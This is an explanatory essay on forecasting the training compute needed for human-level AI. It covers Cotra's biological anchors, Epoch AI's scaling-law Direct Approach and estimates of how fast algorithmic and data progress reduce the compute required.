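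In his view, the compute needed for human-level AI depends mainly on how much people know about building it. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers had reached that speed by then, but nobody knew how to build human-level AI with them.

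Yudkowsky also argues that such estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. A forecaster can only calculate how much compute existing methods need, while researchers keep looking for methods that need less and rarely forget those they have. He recalls somebody calculating in about 2006 that human-level AI would take some 10^43 operations, the amount evolution had used. Gradient descent, the method that now trains neural networks, turned out to need far less compute for its search than evolution did.

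Cotra's model allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady halving of the compute required could represent them. At her rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. That would imply, absurdly in his view, that a programmer with the techniques of 2006, before the deep learning boom, could have matched any AI system of 2021 by using 50 times as much compute.

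Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the estimate was meant to bound the date of transformative AI, not pinpoint it. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) quotes Cotra's reasoning that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. A new method would make transformative AI arrive sooner than the model implied, which is consistent with an upper bound.

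Yudkowsky had already objected that the estimate is an upper bound only if the compute-intensive approach would work, and he suspected it would not. He expected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design would probably work, given decades of further innovation.

Karnofsky's answer works better as a defense of the upper bound than of the median. Cotra had recommended treating the result as a rough central estimate, because she thought other considerations offset the tendency to overestimate. Yudkowsky's point about the direction of error applies to that reading. If 2050 is only an upper bound, AI that arrives in 2030 does not contradict it, but the bound does not help someone decide whether to prepare for 2030. Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, but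 Karnofsky was right that the route could produce much more capable models, since GPT-3's descendants have kept improving well past GPT-4 in the years after the exchange.

### Learning as efficiently as a brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in a September 2021 post that one route to human-level AI would need less compute. On his account, the genome supplies a learning algorithm and a person learns nearly everything else after birth. If researchers worked out that algorithm, they could run it for the equivalent of one childhood instead of repeating evolution's search. The lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave only 5 percent weight, would then be the relevant one.

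At 10^15 FLOP per second, a 32-year lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, about three times GPT-3's training compute and a fortieth of Llama 3.1 405B's. People also learn from much less text than these models do. Someone who read for every second of those 32 years would read about 3.5 billion words, roughly 1 percent of the tokens in GPT-3's training run. Large language models may therefore be an inefficient way to produce intelligence, and their training compute a poor guide to what a brain-like system would need.

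The weakness in this argument is that nobody has the algorithm. The brain proves that an efficient one exists, but researchers could use a great deal of compute on failed attempts before finding it. The 10^24 FLOP covers only a single successful run, not those attempts. The anchor also gives no date, because progress on this route would depend more on ideas than on chip prices. If Byrnes is right, a developer could reach human-level AI with a training run that uses an unremarkable amount of compute by today's standards.

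### The parameter that went wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander credits her with foreseeing that more compute would keep improving AI and that companies would spend enormous sums on it. But most forecasts now put human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022.

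Alexander also considers a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. A commenter on Yudkowsky's later post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thinks Cotra's dates were too late mainly because her model lacked this loop. Alexander disagrees, because progress was already well ahead of the forecast when he wrote, even though AI had barely begun to speed up its own development.

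He relies instead on a 2025 review of Davidson's model by John Crox, who compared its inputs with data and projections from Epoch AI. The comparison uses effective compute, which is the physical compute in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but Crox's figure is 10.7.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Crox's figures from Epoch AI |
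|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency from software | about 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | about 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. It was a little low, partly because the forecasters ignored that companies were making their training runs longer. They made a larger error on software progress, which they put at 30 percent a year instead of 200 percent. That error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

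Effective compute actually grew by a factor of 10.7 per year, about 3 times the forecast factor of 3.6. Over six years, the forecast implies a 2,200-fold increase, while the later figures imply a 1.5-million-fold increase, which is about 700 times larger.

The medium-horizon anchor is 10^11 times GPT-3's training compute. Starting from 2020, developers would need about 20 years to reach it at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, or about 11 years at 10.7 times a year, which gives 2031. Crox ran Davidson's full model with the newer figures and got 2030.

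Cotra based her rate of software progress mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They used ImageNet, a test in which a program has to identify what a photograph shows. A network called AlexNet set a record on it in 2012. Hernandez and Brown retrained leading models from the next seven years, stopped each one when it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations used. EfficientNet-B0, a 2019 model, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. Across the six models they tested, the compute required halved about every 16 months.

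A halving every 16 months is a gain of 68 percent a year, more than twice the rate Cotra assumed. She chose a lower rate, reasoning that researchers could work directly on ImageNet scores but not on the performance of a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and expected many readers to change her assumption.

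Her adjustment explains only about a third of the error in software progress. If she had used the ImageNet rate unchanged, effective compute in her model would have grown about 4.7 times a year, still less than half of 10.7. The rest of the error came from using progress in matching AlexNet, an old image classifier, to estimate progress in the most advanced AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured software progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the large reductions in the compute it required.

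Before the retrospective, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had identified the underlying problem, which was that Cotra used wide ranges for the compute required but single values for software progress and for the rate at which hardware got cheaper. The model therefore could not show how much the date depended on those two values, and it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

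### Whether the method deserves a second chance

Alexander thinks the approach held up fairly well. Correcting one or two inputs would have made its 2020 forecast match the 2026 consensus. He concedes that several anchors were strange, but says the high and low ones roughly cancel out. The anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, is near the middle, and using it alone barely changes the forecast date.

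He also argues that the shortest horizon is now ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours and are still not human-level. But Cotra's horizon concerns how long a model waits for feedback during training, not the length of the tasks it can do. Language models get feedback on every word for most of their training, and they have still learned to do long tasks. If anything, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, under which human-level AI would need 300 to 3,000 times less compute than under the medium-horizon one.

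Critics of Alexander's partial defense reject the idea that the extreme anchors cancel out. They argue that a method that gives 10 percent of the weight to a count of nematode computations is too far removed from the question for even its middle estimates to be trusted. They also dispute his claim that the paradigm has not changed. Recent models have improved partly by reasoning at length before they answer, and GPT-5 seems to have used only a few times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. Cotra's model had no parameter for improvement from longer reasoning. One reader replied that the gain was real but limited, since very long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

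The critics' best argument is that the model's output depends too much on its user's judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, recalls adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. If the same model can give 2030 or 2050 depending on who uses it, most of the information comes from the user. Kokotajlo replies that working through the model changed his intuitions, and that he did not choose inputs to fit them. The model's structure was compatible with his better forecast, but his experience doesn't show that the anchors contributed to it.

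If software improves faster than Cotra assumed, it also matters more which year's algorithms her anchors describe. She meant them to describe those of 2020. To estimate how far these fell short of the brain, she compared other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and settled on a penalty of roughly 300-fold. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, observes that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given about the same penalty 20 years earlier or later.

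At Cotra's rate of 30 percent a year, 20 years of software progress reduces the compute required by a factor of about 190. At 200 percent a year, the factor is about 3.5 billion. The same penalty cannot be right at both the start and the end of such a period, and the comparisons give no reason to prefer one year over another.

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* (2023) avoids estimating software progress by assuming that developers will be about as efficient as nature by the time they have as much raw compute as nature used. Cotra told its author that this assumption was reasonable. It puts the lifetime anchor at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, which developers have already exceeded. The ranges for evolution run from 10^31 FLOP, for a greatly accelerated version, to 10^43 FLOP, for the evolution of mammals.

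## An upper bound on compute from scaling laws

Researchers can estimate the compute needed for human-level work from how language models' errors shrink as training compute grows, without comparing computers to brains. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) extends that trend to the point where an expert could no longer tell a model's writing from a person's. The method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, assumes that a model nobody can distinguish from an expert is at least as competent as one. The compute needed to train such a model is then an upper bound on the compute needed to automate the expert's task.

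### The Chinchilla law

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D.

The Direct Approach uses a law from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

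L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, E, which even a perfect predictor would have because writing is never fully predictable. It corresponds to giving the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 18 percent. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. Both shrink slowly. Ten times as many parameters divide the second term by 2.2, and ten times as many tokens divide the third by 1.9.

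The law is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their findings. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. More compute could reduce this by at most the sum of the last two terms, about 0.25 nats.

### From loss to imitation

The excess over the irreducible loss also measures how easy it is to tell the model's text from human text. Suppose that at some point in a sentence people write "a" and "the" equally often, while a model assigns a probability of 60 percent to "the" and 40 percent to "a". The model's average loss on human text there is 0.7136 nats and a perfect predictor's is 0.6931, so the excess is about 0.0204 nats.

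A judge who knows both sets of probabilities could use each word as evidence of whether the human or the model is writing. Each "the" favors the model by a factor of 0.6/0.5, and each "a" favors the human by 0.5/0.4. The judge multiplies these factors or, equivalently, adds their logarithms. If a human is writing, the evidence moves toward "human" by an average of 0.0204 nats per word, the same number as before. For any pair of distributions, the excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence each token gives a perfect judge.

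A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90 percent sure needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 = 2.20 nats of evidence. One time in ten, the judge will reach that level of confidence in the wrong answer, so the average evidence at the stopping point is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. The expected number of tokens is therefore

k ≈ 1.76 / (L − E)

This comes to 86 words for the model that overuses "the" and 7 tokens for Chinchilla. Halving the excess doubles the number of tokens.

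Human judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that these judges learn s times more slowly than a perfect judge, where s is a constant that multiplies k. They proposed measuring s by having volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90 percent sure who wrote it. They had no such data, so they polled their colleagues, whose median estimate was about 53. At that value, a human judge would need about 380 tokens, or 280 words, to recognize Chinchilla.

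### The compute needed to imitate a scientific paper

Epoch AI chose scientific research as its example of a task that would transform the economy if AI could do it cheaply, and used the length of a typical paper as a guide to the length of the task. An average paper has 8.4 pages. At 500 words a page and 0.75 words per token, that is 5,600 tokens. To imitate a scientist for that long, a model needs an excess loss of at most

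L − E = 1.76 × 53 / 5,600 ≈ 0.0167 nats

This is a fifteenth of Chinchilla's excess. The next step is to find the cheapest combination of N and D that achieves it. Training takes about 6ND operations, so 1 percent more parameters cost as much as 1 percent more tokens. In the cheapest combination, each must therefore reduce the loss by the same amount:

0.34 × 406.4 / N^0.34 = 0.28 × 410.7 / D^0.28

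The parameter term then makes up 0.28/0.62, or 45 percent, of the excess, and the data term makes up the rest. Solving each separately gives

406.4 / N^0.34 = 0.0075, so N ≈ 8 × 10^13 parameters

410.7 / D^0.28 = 0.0091, so D ≈ 4 × 10^16 tokens

C ≈ 6 × N × D ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP

That is about 40,000 times the compute of the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It is also close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor, though the two methods have little in common.

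The result is extremely sensitive to the inputs. Under the formula, k grows only as the 0.154 power of compute, so doubling the length of the task multiplies the compute by about 90. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Task length | Judge's slowdown | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens | 53 | 2 × 10^31 |
| 11,200 tokens | 53 | 2 × 10^33 |
| 21,000 tokens | 53 | 1 × 10^35 |
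| 5,600 tokens | 290 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 5,600 tokens | 9.8 | 1 × 10^36 |

In Epoch AI's forecast, 21,000 tokens is the middle of the range, and the slowdowns of 9.8 and 290 are the 15th and 85th percentiles. The poll's uncertainty about human judges is therefore enough on its own to spread the compute estimate over almost ten orders of magnitude.

### Why imitation demands more than the task

A perfect imitator of human text has to reproduce people's spelling mistakes, favorite phrases and digressions in the right proportions, since a judge could use any of them to tell the imitator from a person. Matching these habits doesn't help with scientific work. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of Go, which a program can play very well without playing like a person. There may also be ways to automate a task that take less compute than imitation, which is why they call the result a soft upper bound.

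The estimate is an upper bound only if imitation over the chosen length is enough, which is doubtful for science. A 5,600-token paper may report a year of laboratory work. A model could write such a paper about an experiment that never took place, and a judge who saw only the text might not notice. The calculation also assumes that language is a stationary, ergodic process, meaning that a long enough sample reveals the statistics of the whole. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) asks whether this is true of texts that contain new scientific discoveries.

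### Extrapolating far beyond the data

The model in the example has about 5,000 times as many parameters as the largest one Hoffmann and colleagues used for their fit, and 80,000 times as many training tokens. Its training compute is therefore more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the fitted range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far such forecasts can extend, using smaller models to predict a larger model's success rate on a benchmark. The forecasts were useful when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the larger model's compute, and unreliable when they had less. That test forecast success rates rather than loss, but the Direct Approach extrapolates across a compute ratio a million times greater.

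The constants have already changed once. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the published exponents were rounded too coarsely. Their version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

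With these constants, the estimate for the scientific paper falls to about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, about 120 times lower than before. Undoing the rounding accounts for a factor of about two of this reduction.

Both the corrected fit and a later check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), support Chinchilla's original recommendation to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Developers use that advice within or near the range of the data, where both formulas fit fairly well. But for the imaginary model, the original formula gives about 500 tokens per parameter and the corrected one gives about 13.

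A more basic problem is that nobody can observe the irreducible loss, E, so researchers infer it from the same curve they want to extrapolate. In the corrected fit, E has a standard error of 0.03 nats, almost twice the excess the example allows. If the true minimum were 0.03 lower than the estimate, a model that seemed to have an excess of 0.0167 would really have 0.0467, and a judge would recognize it after 2,000 tokens instead of 5,600.

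The minimum also depends on how much of a text the model can use. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well models predict web text when given more of it. Predictions were still improving after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of leveling off. An estimate of E from models given shorter passages may therefore be too high for a model that can use a whole book.

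More recent work has not settled the number. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) still had to extrapolate to get a minimum of 0.593 bits per byte for its test text. The best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. At four or five characters per token, the gap is roughly 0.12 to 0.15 nats per token, which is seven to nine times the excess the example allows.

### Limited data and rare blunders

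The example also requires 4 × 10^16 tokens of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, as estimated with the 6ND rule. If developers could never find more text than Llama used, the data term would stay at 0.083 nats, and a human judge would recognize even an infinitely large model after about 1,100 tokens.

The formula assumes that every token is new, but developers can train on the same text repeatedly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* that just adding repetitions and parameters leads to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of general patterns. With much stronger regularization, which discourages overfitting, the loss kept falling as models grew, but it approached a limit. The formula's constants might also be different for scientific papers, because Hoffmann and colleagues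 fitted their law mostly to web pages and books.

Errors in long tasks are harder to fix with more data, because rare blunders barely raise the loss. Suppose a model writes exactly like a scientist, except that each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being something no scientist would write. Its excess loss is 0.001 nats, and the formula implies that a human judge would need about 93,000 tokens to recognize it. But anyone who knows the subject would spot the first blunder, which comes after 1,000 tokens on average. The chance that a 5,600-token paper contains no blunders is 0.4 percent.

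*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* raises a similar objection, comparing such blunders to the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. The blunders can also compound when the model works alone, because it then builds on its own earlier output, including any mistakes. During training, it predicts each token from text that people wrote, so the loss on that text does not measure how well it recovers from its own mistakes.

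### Turning the bound into a forecast

Epoch AI made two adjustments before using the bound to predict a date. One reduced the probability of values up to and somewhat above 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount used in the largest training run at the time, because the original distribution gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used without producing transformative AI.

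The other adjustment, in July 2023, moved the distribution toward lower compute. Epoch AI reasoned that the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude above the true requirement, and scaled the distribution by 5/7 around 10^25 FLOP. If the scaling applies to the exponent, 10^25 stays where it is and the 2 × 10^31 from the example becomes about 3 × 10^29:

25 + (5/7) × (31.3 − 25) = 29.5

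The estimate of 10^35 FLOP for a 21,000-token task would fall further, to about 1.5 × 10^32 FLOP. The fraction 5/7 is a judgment and does not follow from the scaling law or the theory of the perfect judge.

Epoch AI combined the result with projections of spending, chip performance and software progress. Its model gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050, with a median of 2029, compared with Cotra's earlier median of 2052. Much of the difference comes from software progress. Epoch AI started from a historical rate of about 2.5-fold a year in image recognition, while Cotra had assumed 1.3-fold. Epoch AI presented the forecast as an illustration of what the trends imply, not as its authors' overall view.

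### What models do with far less compute

The formula can also predict how long a model could pass for a person, given the compute used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. With a slowdown of 53, a judge would be able to tell it from a person after about 670 tokens. For Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure is about 1,100 tokens, or 800 words. The corrected constants raise the Grok 4 figure to about 2,000 tokens.

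Models can work reliably for much longer than they could pass for human. In 2026 a Claude model worked for about 60 hours to find the attack on HAWK, and another generated 14 million tokens on the way to refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic has not published the training compute of either model, but even if each took 100 times as much as Grok 4, the original formula would predict that they could pass for human for only about 2,200 tokens, or a few pages.

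These results are consistent with an upper bound, but they suggest it is very loose for mathematics and code, where a computer can often check the answer. They are weaker evidence about laboratory science, where a model cannot test its ideas by calculation alone.

Software progress explains part of the gap, since the bound assumes the algorithms of 2022. At Crox's rate of threefold a year, four years of progress would make 5 × 10^26 FLOP equivalent to about 4 × 10^28 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. That is still 500 times less than the example requires.

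Reinforcement learning probably explains more. It rewards a model for succeeding at a task, whether or not its writing resembles a person's. A model trained this way may get better at the task while becoming easier to tell apart from a human and worse at predicting human text. It can also learn to check its output and correct mistakes, so one mistake doesn't have to ruin a long task. The Direct Approach has no term for these effects or for the gains from letting a model reason for longer.

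According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, probably because OpenAI could improve the model faster by putting more effort into the later stages of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not much better than smaller rivals.

Another method drops imitation and fits a curve to performance on the tasks themselves. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a simple power law relates training compute to accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. This method avoids guessing how observant a human judge is, but it works only for tasks that already have a test and that smaller models can sometimes pass.

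## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Every bound on training compute assumes the algorithms of a particular year, which is 2020 for Cotra's anchors and 2022 for the Direct Approach. Better algorithms and data have since reduced the compute required, and the rate of this software progress determines how long a bound stays useful. As the requirement falls, a lower bound can become false, and an upper bound remains true but becomes too loose to be informative.

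The compute needed for a given capability is unlikely to rise again, because developers rarely forget a method. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates one of them, continued algorithmic progress, as almost impossible to reverse. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A thousandfold fall takes more than six years at the lower rate and less than two at the higher rate.

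### Tracking the cheapest model

The most direct way to measure software progress is to choose a test score and find, for each date, the least training compute any model had used to reach it. If that minimum falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in six months, the requirement is falling 100-fold a year. With several such minimums, researchers can plot compute on a logarithmic scale against date, fit a line, and measure its slope.

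Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, estimated in 2025 how fast the compute needed for a given capability had fallen among models released since 2023. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate trend line for every fifth point on the index. The required compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an average that gave more weight to the lines he trusted most. His personal estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, according to a table in Epoch AI's newsletter.

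Each of Scher's lines depends on two to eight models, so one unusual model can change the slope a lot. One line fell about 30,000-fold a year. In an even more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would be 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. More likely, Grok 4 used far more compute than its capabilities required.

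The first model to reach a score sets the starting point, so if its developer used compute inefficiently, the later fall in compute looks too steep. When Scher left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that a critic considered inefficient, his weighted average dropped from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16.

Comparisons over longer periods can give lower rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed for the same score. By that estimate, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

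### Fitting a model of compute, date and capability

A statistical model can use data from every system whose compute is known, not only the record holders. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla law and replaced its parameters N and training tokens D with effective values that grow with the year of publication, Y:

N_eff = N × e^(g × (Y − Y₀))

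D_eff = D × e^(h × (Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are growth rates that the researchers estimate from the data. A newer model performs as if it had more parameters and more training text than it has. Because training compute is about 6ND, the two rates add together. If parameter efficiency and data efficiency each doubled every 16 months, the compute needed for a fixed loss would halve every 8 months.

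Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by testing how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 3 each year. The preprint gave a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. The published version widened this to 2 to 22 months, or a yearly fall by a factor of between 1.5 and 64.

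The most familiar estimate is still 3 times a year, but it covers only pretraining, the main training run on a large body of text, and its data end in 2023. The method also cannot easily separate software progress from growth in compute, because both rose together. It assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, he later estimated 3 times a year using a different statistical model, with an interval from 2 to 40.

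Newer models need harder tests, and few tests stay useful for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training compute, k is the gain from using more of it, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three of Meta's Llama families, because models in one family have the same training recipe but different amounts of compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of software progress was worth as much as multiplying compute by

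e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives 4 times a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. The paper also directly tracked the models that reached a given capability with the least compute, which gave a central estimate of 10 times a year and a range from 2 to 400.

### A best guess of tenfold a year

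Anson Ho, who is first author on both papers, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, counting all training compute, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He added that this guess might change from day to day.

| Evidence | Method | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
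| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Common scale for 38 benchmarks, 2025 | Statistical model | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| The same scale | Cheapest models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Scher's index lines, 2023–2025 | Cheapest models | 16 times (median), 60 times (weighted) | 2 to 30,000 |
| Scher's personal estimate, 2025 | Judgment | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's personal estimate, 2026 | Judgment | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

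The ranges are not directly comparable, since some are statistical intervals and others are the spread between individual results. Cotra's assumption of a 1.3-fold fall per year is below every central estimate. The evidence that the compute needed falls severalfold each year is fairly good, because different methods and datasets agree on it, but the evidence for any particular number is poor.

The higher estimates may be too high, in part because developers tune their models to popular benchmarks. A new model that used less compute may match an older one on a test but do worse at real work. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more doubt about fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

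Training after the main run also complicates these estimates. According to Epoch AI, the first models to reason at length before answering gained as much on some science and math tests as they would have from about ten times more training compute. But these models use more compute for each answer, which offsets part of the reduction in training compute. Developers publish little about how much compute they use after pretraining, and estimates that leave it out understate the compute used to train newer models.

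### Distillation and better data

If training became ten times more efficient each year, it would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are, and suspects that much of the improvement came from better training data.

One way to get better data is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Ordinary text shows only which word came next, but the teacher's outputs can also give the probability of every other word, so the student learns more from each sentence. A developer without access to those probabilities can still train on the teacher's written answers.

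Estimates of software progress usually count only the compute used to train the student. But as with DistilBERT, only a developer who already has the teacher can make this saving, so distillation helps developers catch up more than it helps the leaders advance. Governments that want to know how quickly others can copy an existing capability should count the savings from distillation, but they should not assume that a student could have been trained without its teacher. A rule that prevents the first large training run also prevents anyone from distilling the resulting model.

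It is unclear how much of the measured progress comes from distillation. The 2025 estimate of 6 times a year excluded models that Ho and colleagues knew to be distilled, and including them lowered it to about 5. But developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. OpenAI's o3, for instance, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

Developers also filter web pages more carefully and have models write practice material. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading term for all the improvement that more compute doesn't explain. Epoch AI finds it suggestive that developers pay so much for data. Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

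*Pretraining progress is mostly data* measured the effects of better data and better training recipes separately. Researchers took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The 2019 text came only from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 text came from much larger collections of web pages, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

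The two gains partly overlapped. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold improvement, but the best recipe and data together gave only about a 15-fold one, or 1.57 times a year. This rate is much lower than the estimates for large models. The experiment did not include text written by models or by paid experts, and some of the newer recipes were meant for larger runs. Data quality may also matter more for small models, which have less room to store what they learn from poor text.

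### Innovations that save more at larger scale

The other likely cause is that some innovations save more compute as training runs get larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new designs side by side. They began with a small modern language model of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its components with older ones. Most of the newer components had saved little. A newer formula for the signals inside the network reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of marking word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Reversing four such improvements together increased the compute needed only 1.33-fold, less than the 3.43-fold increase expected if the gains had multiplied.

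Changing the whole design made more difference. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. The transformer, which nearly all language models now use, relates each token directly to earlier ones. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The transformer's advantage grew about fourfold when its compute grew thirtyfold.

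Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they used as the typical size of a leading training run in 2025. They also added published estimates for improvements they had not tested. The total reduction in compute relative to an LSTM was 21,400-fold. Switching to the transformer accounts for a factor of 846, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and training text accounts for another factor of nearly 10. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 91 percent of the total.

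No experiment has shown a saving close to 20,000-fold. The LSTMs in the study used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extends the trend by about six orders of magnitude. It measures the fall from the compute an LSTM would need to match the 2025 model, which is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is roughly eight times as much as Grok 4 used, and no developer has trained any model with that much.

This limits how well the past rate predicts future savings. A bound based on an existing transformer already includes the savings from switching to transformers, so developers cannot get them again. But the measured rate can stay high even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues show that, as developers use more compute each year, modern models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same models have a constant twofold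 advantage, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

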